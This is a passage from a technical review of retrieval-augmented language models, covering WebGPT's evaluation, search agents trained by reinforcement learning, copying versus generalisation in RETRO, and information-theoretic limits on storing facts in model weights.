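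$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

The final WebGPT system answers each question 64 times and keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest. Judges preferred these best-of-64 answers to the cloned model's answers 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the score, and judges preferred that version to the cloned model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-64 alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of the main tests.

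### How much of the success was retrieval?

The largest WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64 sampling. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. ("I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.) GPT-3 scored lower on both measures.

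| Comparison | Result | What differs between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 and the demonstrators | Preferred 56% of the time | A model with 64 attempts or a person with one; both browse |
| Best-of-64 and top Reddit answers | Preferred 69% of the time | Almost everything |
| Best-of-64 and the cloned model | Preferred 68% of the time | Number of attempts, use of the reward model; both browse |
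| Best-of-64 and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA | Higher on both measures | Browsing, demonstrations, feedback, sampling, scoring method |
| GPT-3 with and without WebGPT's output on TriviaQA | 69.5% and 58.7% correct | Browsing, demonstrations, computation |

The demonstrators had the same browser as the model, so the 56% doesn't measure the value of having one. It seems to depend heavily on the selection step. On the reward model's scale, the 68% preference over the cloned model is a lead of 0.75 points, and the 56% preference over the demonstrators is a lead of 0.24. If human preferences followed that scale exactly, the cloned model would trail the demonstrators by 0.51 points, and judges would prefer its answers only about 37% of the time. Since the cloned model also browses, it was probably picking the best of 64 attempts that moved the model from losing to the demonstrators to beating them.

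Even the comparison between best-of-64 and the cloned model does not fully separate the effect of feedback from that of retrieval. Nakano and colleagues note that 64 attempts can cover many more websites, and that the reward model scores the results after the browsing is done. Some of the benefit of sampling may therefore come from reading more.

The TruthfulQA result mixes all of these causes. Human judges scored WebGPT, while an automated metric scored GPT-3. The contractors were also instructed to favour trustworthy sources, which could make answers more truthful regardless of how much the model read. With a cautious prompt, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions.

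The TriviaQA experiment, in an appendix, is the best evidence about browsing. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 256 trivia questions, once with WebGPT's output included in the input and once without. They generated that output using the cloned model with a single attempt per question, without the reward model or best-of-64 sampling.

| TriviaQA questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with WebGPT's output |
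|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7 | 69.5 |
| Question overlaps with the training set | 75.9 | 86.3 |
| Neither question nor answer overlaps | 39.0 | 52.4 |

The gain was 10.8 points overall and 13.4 points on questions with no overlap, so repeated questions do not explain it. The gain still reflects more than the retrieved text, because WebGPT had learned from thousands of demonstrations, 143 of them on TriviaQA, and a browsing session runs a very large model many times before GPT-3 answers.

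Browsing also did no better than automatic retrieval on TriviaQA. UnitedQA, a conventional system that receives passages without choosing them, scored 70.5 with far less computation, although it had trained on many more TriviaQA questions.

WebGPT's evaluation lacks a version of GPT-3 trained on the demonstrators' answers, with its own preference comparisons and best-of-64 sampling, but no browser. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the 56% or 69% preference rate depended on web access.

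### What a second query can add

A trivia question usually needs one fact, which a single lookup can find. Sequential search should help more when the question does not name the thing to look up, as in "Which river runs past the city that hosted the 1920 Summer Olympics?" We can reuse the three passages from the earlier example, again with invented embeddings. The question's embedding is (0.768, 0.576, 0.28), and the embedding of a follow-up query, "Which river is Antwerp on?", is (0.28, 0.576, 0.768).

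| Stored passage | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Antwerp hosted the Summer Olympics of 1920. | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Paris hosted the Summer Olympics of 1924. | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| The port of Antwerp lies on the river Scheldt. | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The passage with the answer comes last in the first search because it mentions neither the Olympics nor 1920. In a real datastore, thousands of passages about other Games and other rivers would rank above it. But the first search returns the word "Antwerp", and a query containing that word finds the Scheldt immediately.

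In general, let $q_t$ be the query at step $t$ and $d_t$ the text it returns. A single lookup uses a query that depends only on $x$. A search agent, meaning a model that controls its own searches, computes

$$q_1 = g(x), \qquad q_{t+1} = g(x, d_1, \dots, d_t), \qquad \hat{y} = f(x, d_1, \dots, d_T).$$

The function $g$ is the model writing its next query, and $T$ is the number of searches.

Sending many queries at once, such as one for each plausible host city, can achieve the same effect for a two-step question but scales badly. A five-step question has four intermediate answers. With 20 candidates for each, there would be up to 160,000 combinations to cover in advance, while an agent that finds each answer in turn needs five queries.

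The disadvantage of searching in steps is that an early mistake affects every later step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step chain succeeds about 59% of the time. But an agent can notice that a search has failed and try another, whereas Tang and colleagues note that a single retrieval cannot recover from a bad first query.

The follow-up also adds little if the model already knows the intermediate fact. A model that remembers Antwerp can search for the river directly, and one that remembers the Scheldt needs no search. Models now often know the facts that older tests ask for. HotpotQA is a set of questions that combine facts from different passages. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered up to 69% of them with search turned off. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the facts are much harder to find, it answered 2%.

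### Learning to search by trial and error

WebGPT's demonstrations were slow to collect. Later researchers prompted models to alternate between reasoning and searching, or trained them on worked examples. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that good examples are hard to produce at scale. In 2025, several groups replaced these examples with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

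*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets a model reason in writing and put a query between two special markers whenever it needs information. The software runs the search, inserts the results into the text, and lets the model continue until it answers or reaches a limit on its actions. In training, the model receives a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matches the reference and 0 for any other answer.

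Suppose the model tries one question eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. GRPO, one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues used, rescales these differences and uses them to update the model. Training makes the text of the successful attempts, including the search queries, more likely and the text of the others less likely. It skips the retrieved passages because the model did not write them. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method that also gives the model no examples of reasoning to imitate.

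A reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish useful searches from pointless ones. If an agent makes one useful search and three pointless ones, then answers correctly, training reinforces all four. Tang and colleagues describe newer methods that reward individual searches, for example according to how much information each one provides.

Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, Search-R1 outperformed systems with ordinary retrieval by a relative 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter model. Those systems used the same underlying models and retriever, so the figures measure what learning to search adds to retrieval. These gains combine the effects of better queries, repeated searches and practice at answering this type of question. Jin and colleagues also trained a baseline by reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search engine,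 which is close to the control that WebGPT lacked, but the 41% and 20% figures are not comparisons with that baseline.

### The same model with and without search

Comparisons from 2026 avoid much of WebGPT's confound by testing one finished model twice, with the same weights and human feedback both times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, used an automated pipeline to write 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on facts published since the start of 2026. The models could make up to 40 calls per question to search Google and open pages. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) includes a similar test on BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 1,266 questions about obscure but older facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects.

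| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoBrowseComp, English | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.0 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| EvoBrowseComp, Chinese | Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.0 | 38.3 | 24.3 |
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4 | 69.8 | 49.4 |
| BrowseComp | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 73.0 | 28.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

The BrowseComp scores count a question as solved if any of four attempts is right, so they are higher than single-attempt scores would be. The tools on BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam also include running code, so even the 4.1 points are not all due to search.

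EvoBrowseComp gives the clearest result. All models ran at maximum reasoning effort both with and without tools, so those without tools also had plenty of computation, but reasoning cannot recover a fact published after training. Model size did not help without tools either. Among four Qwen3.5 models of 27 to 397 billion parameters, English scores without tools stayed below 3%, while scores with tools rose from 25% for the smallest to 42% for the largest. The larger models were better at finding and using the information, even though they had not stored more of it in training.

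Most of this gain must be the novelty premium introduced earlier, because the test deliberately uses questions whose answers are outside the training data. BrowseComp is harder to interpret because its facts are old enough that the models may have trained on some of the relevant pages. If they did, part of the 28 to 49 points is an access benefit, but only someone with the training data could measure how much.

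Search adds much less on questions that depend less on obscure or recent facts. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of knowledge across academic disciplines, web search raised the scores of five leading models by only 1.5 to 5.2 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were chosen partly because a quick search does not answer them, the gain from tools has shrunk as Anthropic's models have improved, from 7.0 points for Claude Opus 5 to 6.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found in a small experiment that search made the numerical estimates of four models worse overall.

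A high score with search can reflect knowledge that the model already had. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score within about three points of each other on BrowseComp when they have tools, but MiniMax scores 24 points higher without them. *REDSearcher* (2026) therefore recommends judging search agents by the gap between their scores with and without tools. This measure is also flawed, because a model that already answers most questions from memory has less room to improve.

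*LiveBrowseComp* also examined how agents choose their queries. It traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared, using BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own guesses rather than anything it had retrieved, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Current agents thus use one result to form the next query, as in the Antwerp example, less often than their scores might suggest.

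The researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, to see what happens when guessing fails. Every model scored below 2% without tools and between 28% and 43% with them. The scores with tools on BrowseComp were 51% to 77%, although people found the two sets about equally hard. Many BrowseComp searches had ended after a few turns, apparently because the agent was only confirming a guess, but few searches on the new questions were that short.

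## Copying from overlapping text

WebGPT's software blocked pages that overlapped with the question or the reference answer. RETRO filtered its datastore less strictly, removing a stored document only if it and a test document had at least 80% of their 13-token sequences in common. A web page that quotes two paragraphs of a long test article would easily pass this filter. The least favorable explanation of RETRO's gains is therefore that the model copies parts of the test text that are repeated in the datastore.

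### RETRO's measure of overlap

To find out how much copying mattered, Borgeaud and colleagues cut the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens. For each chunk $C$, they retrieved the ten nearest chunks from the training data, along with their continuations, and found the longest unbroken run of tokens that $C$ shared with any of them. If the run has $s$ tokens and the chunk has $m$, the overlap is

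$$r(C) = \frac{s}{m}.$$

A value of 1 means that the whole chunk appears in the training data.

For example, if the chunk is "competitors at the 1920 Summer Olympics in Antwerp" (eight tokens, one per word) and its only neighbour is "Antwerp hosted the 1920 Summer Olympics after the war", the longest shared run is "the 1920 Summer Olympics", so $r(C) = 4/8 = 0.5$. "Antwerp" is in both texts but doesn't count because it lies outside the run.

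The next step is to score the model only on chunks whose overlap is at most some limit $\alpha$:

$$\text{bpb}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} \ell(C)}{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} N(C)},$$

where $\ell(C)$ is the total loss on the chunk in bits and $N(C)$ is its length in bytes. Suppose a test set has three chunks of 50 bytes each, with these invented losses:

| Chunk | $r(C)$ | Bits without retrieval | Bits with retrieval |
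|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a stored text | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| The Olympics chunk | 0.5 | 50 | 35 |
| Mostly new text | 0.125 | 70 | 65 |

With $\alpha = 1$, all three chunks count, and the scores are 150/150 = 1.00 without retrieval and 105/150 = 0.70 with it. Lowering $\alpha$ removes the copied text:

| $\alpha$ | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
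| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.125 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.10 |

If copying long passages were the whole explanation, the gain would disappear at low $\alpha$. In this example, a third of it remains.

On C4 and WikiText-103, overlap helped RETRO more than it helped the baseline. The baseline also did better on chunks with more overlap, presumably because it had memorised some of its training text. On the news summaries, which had almost no overlap with the training data, RETRO's gain over the baseline was small and roughly constant. RETRO beat the baseline even at $\alpha = 0.125$, where each 64-token chunk shares at most eight consecutive tokens with its neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO both copies and generalises from what it retrieves, and that leaked test text explains only "a modest fraction" of its gains.

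### Overlap token by token

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, reached a different conclusion. They rebuilt RETRO with 425 million parameters and a datastore of 52 billion tokens. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, 42% on GitHub code and only 3% on Wikipedia.

They measured overlap for each token instead of each chunk. A token's overlap $n$ is the length of the longest run of tokens that ends with that token and also appears in a neighbour the model can see. If the model could see the neighbour from the Olympics example, "competitors" would have $n = 0$, "1920" would have $n = 2$ and "Olympics" would have $n = 4$. The final "Antwerp" would have $n = 1$, because the neighbour contains "Antwerp" but not "in Antwerp".

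With retrieval on, the average loss at $n = 5$ was only 6% of the loss at $n = 0$. This is weak evidence on its own, because the last word of a common phrase is easy for any model to predict. Comparing the same tokens with retrieval on and off gives better evidence. On balance, retrieval made tokens with no overlap slightly harder to predict and tokens with any overlap easier. At overlaps of three or more, it made almost no token harder. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains come "almost exclusively" from copying.

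### Why the two readings differ

RETRO's filter limits the longest shared run but not the total amount of shared text. A 64-token chunk could consist of eight 8-token fragments, each present in some neighbour, and still pass at $\alpha = 0.125$. An overlap of two or three tokens already lowers the loss, so the gain on supposedly new chunks could come from copying short fragments, which is a serious objection to the original conclusion.

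But the token measure is biased in the other direction, because it counts a correct word as overlap whenever a neighbour contains it, even if the model had to pick it out from 256 retrieved tokens. For example, one of the Wikipedia articles from September 2021, which are newer than the datastore, is about the novel *Great Circle*. Its neighbours were about other books, but they mentioned reviews in *Publishers Weekly*, and RETRO became much better at predicting that name in the article. Borgeaud and colleagues call this extracting a fact, but the token measure counts it as overlap.

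Sorting tokens by whether the right answer appears in a neighbour also partly determines the result. Any model that moves some probability towards the words in its neighbours will gain when the next word is among them and lose when it isn't. The small loss at $n = 0$ is therefore compatible with a model that chooses carefully among retrieved words, but it suggests that the neighbours' subject helped little in predicting words they did not contain.

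The data differed as well. Norlund and colleagues found many overlaps longer than 64 tokens, which suggests that duplicates were common. Retrieval reduced their model's loss on web text by 7%, but it reduced the loss of DeepMind's model of the same size by only about 2% on C4 with a datastore of 36 billion tokens. More duplicates could explain the larger reduction, although the test texts were different. Norlund and colleagues also tested only one small model, so their result doesn't show what a larger one can do with 1.75 trillion tokens.

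### Searching by words instead of meaning

If shared words matter this much, retrieving passages by shared words should work better than retrieving them by similar meaning. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested this with a RETRO model trained on neighbours found by embeddings. At test time they changed only the retriever, replacing it with BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

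| Retriever at test time | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.00 |
| Embeddings | 10.87 |
| Embeddings, with the top 1,000 results re-ranked by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

Retrieving with BM25 lowered perplexity by 5.05 points, compared with 3.13 for embeddings, even though the model had never trained with BM25. Only 22% of BM25's top four results were among the embedding retriever's top 1,000, so re-ranking those 1,000 with BM25 captured only about a fifth of the extra gain. A chunk's benefit from retrieval also correlated more strongly with the number of tokens it shared with its neighbours (0.49) than with the similarity of their embeddings (0.33).

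This result supports the copying explanation, but meaning may still matter. A shared rare word is often a name, and a passage containing that name is likely to contain relevant facts. Doostmohammadi and colleagues also used only one embedding model in the comparison and did not test question answering or open-ended writing.

### Overlap during training

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, varied the amount of overlap during training. They added RETRO's components to an already trained GPT model with 345 million parameters and trained several versions. Each version had a different cap on how many tokens a neighbour could share, in any order, with the 64-token chunk used to retrieve it. At test time, every version received neighbours with no cap on overlap.

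With caps of up to 32 tokens, the models barely learned to use their neighbours, and perplexity stayed at 10 or above. With caps of 38 or more, perplexity eventually fell to about 5.6. After training on instructions, the models that had learned to use neighbours also scored roughly twice as high on Natural Questions as the others.

The average overlap was 26 tokens with the cap at 32 and 28 with the cap at 38. A two-token difference seems too small to explain such a jump, so a minority of neighbours with high overlap may teach the model to use retrieved text. When too few neighbours qualified, blanks filled the gaps, so strict caps reduced the amount of retrieved text as well as the overlap.

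In a second experiment, they replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the chunk that had prompted the search. The models then approached their best perplexity after about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000, although that best was slightly worse, at 6.1. The paraphrase restates text already in the model's input and adds nothing about what comes next, so it probably helped by teaching the model to attend to the retrieved chunks rather than by giving it words to copy.

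The amount of overlap did not fully predict success either, and Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann accept that counting shared tokens is "not the full story". With paraphrases, the version capped at 25 had an average overlap of 36 tokens and still failed to use its neighbours, while the version capped at 38 had succeeded without paraphrases at an average of 28.

Copying from a model's own input also seems to depend on training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested a cache that finds similar positions earlier in a document and raises the probability of the words that followed them. Adding it to already trained models with 1.7 billion parameters barely changed their perplexity, and the best setting gave the cache at most 0.2% of the weight. Perplexity fell by 0.11 to 0.41 points when models learned during training when and where to copy, including a drop from 9.17 to 9.06 in one comparison.

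### Legitimate copying and test leakage

When Borgeaud and colleagues gave their largest model the opening lines of *Hamlet* with retrieval on, it continued the scene with only a few mistakes. With retrieval off, it made up the dialogue. The model with retrieval also reproduced many digits of pi and several articles of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man. These tasks have exact answers, so the model should copy them from a reliable text.

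RETRO could predict the second and third chunks of WikiText-103's biography of the actor Daniel Radcliffe nearly word for word because its datastore contained web pages with almost the same text. Its score on this article therefore doesn't show how well it predicts new text, which is what a test on held-out text should estimate.

Whether this overlap counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Programmers reuse a lot of standard code, so a system that finds an existing version saves them work. If the datastore will contain similar code in everyday use, the large gain on GitHub is a real benefit to them. But the gain is poor evidence that the model has become better at writing new code.

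### Lower perplexity without better writing

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested a system that mixes a language model's next-token probabilities with probabilities based on similar stored contexts. On WikiText-103, retrieval lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model from 14.8 to 12.6. Three English teachers and editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations. In each pair, one was written with retrieval and one without. They preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, so the test could have missed a modest difference. But automatic measures of text quality showed no consistent improvement either.

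Perplexity depends on the average loss per token, so large improvements on some tokens can outweigh slightly worse predictions on a greater number of others. Retrieval made the correct token more likely in 42% of cases and less likely in the other 58%. Suppose it lowered the loss by 0.7 bits on each token it helped and raised it by 0.1 bits on each of the others. The average reduction would be $0.42 \times 0.7 - 0.58 \times 0.1 = 0.236$ bits per token, enough to lower perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. But a reader of the generated text would still encounter slightly worse predictions at most words.

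The model also searches with human-written text in a perplexity test, but with its own output when it generates, and that output may be unlike anything in the datastore. As the generated text grew longer, the retrieved probabilities became more uncertain, and did so faster than the model's own. An open-ended story also has no single correct continuation, so reproducing a stored one helps much less than it does in a perplexity test.

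The study did not cover RETRO, which uses retrieved text in a different way. In one of DeepMind's examples, RETRO continued a passage about beavers. It stayed on the subject with retrieval on, but moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos without it. However, DeepMind chose the prompt, and the text written with retrieval repeatedly mentions the beavers' teeth and tails.

### What copying leaves unexplained

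Copying long passages can't account for RETRO's gains on the Wikipedia articles from September 2021, which had almost no overlap with the training data. Retrieval reduced the largest model's loss by about 6% on these articles and 4% on the news summaries, compared with 15% on C4. These are different kinds of text, so the figures don't show exactly how much of the C4 gain came from copying, but they suggest that retrieval helps on new text, though much less than on C4.

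Short fragments and single names could still explain much of what remains, as Norlund and colleagues argue, but that would be copying in a weaker sense. To use "Publishers Weekly" from an article about another book, the model has to detect that the new article has reached a similar point, which it can't do just by searching for repeated text.

Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, removed most of the shared wording. They trained models of up to 98 million parameters to fill in blanks in Wikipedia text, and let some of them read a paraphrase of the complete passage. The paraphrases scored 13% on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and 7% without names and digits. The models could still copy a name, but seldom a long phrase.

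Samuel and colleagues then tested the models' recall without the paraphrases. On a set of facts from Wikipedia, the largest model trained with paraphrases scored 41.5, while the same model trained without them scored 53.6. The first model had apparently stored fewer facts in its weights because it could take them from the paraphrases during training.

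## Storing rare facts outside the weights

According to the capacity argument, retrieval helps because a model often has no room in its weights for all the facts it needs. Arbitrary facts do not compress, so a model needs more weights to store more of them, whereas a datastore can add a million facts without enlarging the model. The mathematics is sound, but it explains the gains from retrieval only if models run out of room. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the strongest models have room for most facts in Wikipedia, and that they fail to recall facts more often than they fail to store them.

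### How many bits a fact takes

Suppose a model must remember four arbitrary facts, each with eight possible answers. There are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible lists of answers. A memory of 10 bits has only 1,024 states, so at least three quarters of the lists have no state to represent them. Giving every list its own state takes 12 bits, which is $4 \times \log_2 8$. In general, storing $N$ facts with $M$ possible answers each takes a memory of

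$$B \ge N \log_2 M \text{ bits}.$$

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, turned this count into a minimum number of parameters. If there are $n$ people, attribute $a$ has $V_a$ possible values, and each parameter holds $b$ bits, a model that can store any such set of facts needs

$$P \ge \frac{n}{b} \sum_a \log_2 V_a$$

parameters. Their experiments use invented people, each with one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. Earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li suggest that trained language models hold about 2 bits per parameter, so each person needs about 16 parameters. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 500 million such people, or 2 billion facts. In practice it would hold fewer, because it also needs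 its weights for grammar and everything else.

The count applies only to facts that don't follow from one another. When Houliston and colleagues made relatives more likely to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation, their models needed fewer parameters to store the same number of facts. Sums are an extreme case because, unlike people's birth dates, they all follow from a short rule. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) nevertheless treats sums as facts that a small model would have to memorise, and shows that running code greatly improves a 1-billion-parameter model's ability to check calculations.

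### When the memory is too small

A model that cannot store everything can still store the facts people ask about most. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out the lowest loss it can reach. In their setting, a learner sees a table that gives each of $N$ inputs a random answer out of $M$. It writes down $B$ bits and later has to predict the answers from those bits alone. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency with which input $x$ comes up, with the most frequent input numbered 1. The average loss, in bits, is then at least

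$$\log_2 M \cdot \sum_{x > \lceil B/\log_2 M \rceil} p(x).$$

The proof treats information as a budget:

1. The predictions depend on the table only through the $B$ stored bits, so they contain at most $B$ bits of information about it.
2. Without any information about an input, the loss on its answer is at least $\log_2 M$ bits on average. Each bit of information lowers that by at most one bit.
3. The answers are independent, so the information about the separate inputs adds up to at most $B$. No single input can use more than $\log_2 M$.
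4. The learner therefore does best by spending $\log_2 M$ bits on each of the most frequent inputs until the budget runs out. It pays the full loss on all the others.

Nichani and colleagues also proved a bound for facts with a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital". Suppose there are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation has its own set of $D$ possible answers from a vocabulary of $V$ words. If the vocabulary and the number of subjects are large enough, perfect recall takes at least

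$$B \ge SR \log_2 D + (1-c)\,RD \log_2 \frac{V}{D}$$

bits, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of choosing an answer for every pair of subject and relation, and the second is the cost of knowing which words can be answers at all. With a million subjects, 10 relations, 1,000 answers per relation and a vocabulary of 100,000, the first term is about 100 million bits and the second is less than 70,000. Learning what kind of thing a capital is takes very little memory compared with learning all the capitals.

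Even a very simple network comes close to these bounds. A linear associative memory is a single matrix $W$ that maps an input's embedding $e$ to its answer's embedding $u$. Adding the matrix $u e^\top$ to $W$ stores the pair. If $e$ has length 1, multiplying $W$ by $e$ then returns $u$ plus some interference from the other pairs, and the answer is correct as long as $u$ still scores highest. Nichani and colleagues proved that, with random embeddings of $d$ dimensions, the number of pairs such a matrix can hold grows in proportion to its $d^2$ weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They proved similar results for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

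*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) shows that, in the limit of very large matrices, the best possible $d \times d$ matrix can store $p$ pairs as long as $p \ln p / d^2$ is below 1/2. With $d = 1{,}000$, the formula gives about 46,500 pairs for a million weights. That is about 0.72 bits per weight, since choosing one answer out of $p$ takes $\log_2 p$ bits. In the paper's simulations, smaller matrices stored somewhat more than the formula predicts.

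### A million facts, with room for ten thousand

Suppose people ask about a million facts, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most popular fact comes up a tenth as often as the first. The top $k$ facts then account for a share

$$\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k}{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

of all queries. A model with room for the top 10,000 covers 9.79/14.39, or about 68%. The other 32% of queries fall on facts it cannot hold.

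| Facts the model holds | Share of queries covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 20,000 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Doubling the memory increases the share of queries covered by only about five percentage points, and covering the last 16% of queries takes nine times as much memory as covering the first 84%. If each fact has 1,024 possible answers, storing the 10,000 most popular facts takes 100,000 bits. With that much memory, the bound of Nichani and colleagues gives an average loss of at least 3.2 bits per query. Extra memory reduces the loss more when popularity falls off faster. For frequencies proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the minimum loss with $B$ bits of memory is proportional to $B^{1-\alpha}$, so at $\alpha = 1.5$ a model needs four times the memory to halve the loss.

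A datastore can hold all million facts, but the retriever has to find the right one. If it succeeds 80% of the time and the model always answers with what it retrieves, accuracy rises from 68% to 80%, even though the model now gets some popular facts wrong that it used to get right. If the model uses retrieval only for facts missing from its weights, accuracy rises to 68% + 0.8 × 32%, or about 94%.

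Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that ignoring rare cases raises the error rate when data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but common taken together. If one kind of case occurs exactly once among $n$ training examples, it could be noise that never recurs, or it could make up about $1/n$ of all future cases, and the learner has no way to tell which. In a long-tailed distribution, many of these one-off cases will recur, so a learner has to memorise all of them to minimise its error. If a fifth of the training examples are one-offs, and getting each kind wrong adds $1/(2n)$ to the error rate on average, ignoring them adds 10 percentage points. The learner has to store these examples somewhere, but a datastore can hold them just as well as the weights can.

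### Learning to look facts up

Houliston and colleagues compared the two kinds of storage and proved that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions from a database of any size. It identifies which attribute the question is about, writes the matching database command, copies the person's name into it, and copies the reply into its answer. The number of parameters depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. The facts take up as many bits in the database as they would in the weights, but they take less computation to use, because a standard transformer uses all its weights for every token, while a database lookup only needs to read the relevant record.

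The researchers then trained small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, either to memorise the invented people or to query a database. To recall 95% of the facts from its weights, a model needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact, so it stored roughly one bit per parameter. Models with a database needed no more parameters once there were more than about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, they mostly memorised the answers instead of learning to use the database. When the researchers gave these models a new database, they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer.

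Adding facts to the weights of a finished model can also weaken abilities it already has. Houliston and colleagues taught existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters between 500 and 50,000 new facts. This lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, especially in the smaller models. Models that learned to query a database instead needed fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts, and their scores barely changed. The researchers attribute the damage to limited capacity, but 50,000 of these facts amount to only about 400,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is less than 0.2% of the smallest model's capacity. The damage seems more likely to come from the way this kind of training overwrites existing weights than from a lack of space.

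The comparison also makes retrieval look easier than it is. The database returns the right value whenever the model writes the command correctly, but a search over ordinary text can return a passage about Paris when the question is about Antwerp.

### PopQA: accuracy and popularity

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested whether real models lose rare facts first in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. To build their dataset, PopQA, they turned facts from Wikidata, a public database about people, places and works, into about 14,000 questions. The questions cover 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They measured a fact's popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject. PopQA contains many more obscure subjects than Natural Questions does.

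They gave the questions to ten models with between 1.3 billion and about 175 billion parameters. The best version of GPT-3 answered 35% correctly and GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. But on the 4,000 least popular questions the scores were much closer:

| Model | Accuracy on the 4,000 least popular questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 6 billion parameters | 15% |
| GPT-Neo, 20 billion | 16% |
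| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 19% |

Larger models did better mostly on popular subjects, as in the example with a million facts. Even the low scores on rare facts overstate what the models remembered, because some answers are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and models asked about the colour of something tended to answer "red". Nichani and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified transformer. At one stage in training, its answer depends only on the relation, so it answers a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country.

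Mallen and colleagues then placed one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph before each question, which raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 points. With retrieval, a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without it. The gains were largest on unpopular subjects. On popular ones, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate, because a misleading paragraph could lead them to get questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. The researchers therefore built a system that retrieves only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold. It improved accuracy by up to 10% over the other methods and halved the cost of running GPT-3.

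The PopQA results are consistent with the capacity argument but cannot confirm it. Rare facts appear less often in training, so a model may fail to learn them even when it has plenty of room to store them. If an 8-billion-parameter model can store 2 billion facts, as estimated, lack of space alone probably doesn't explain why models miss rare facts.

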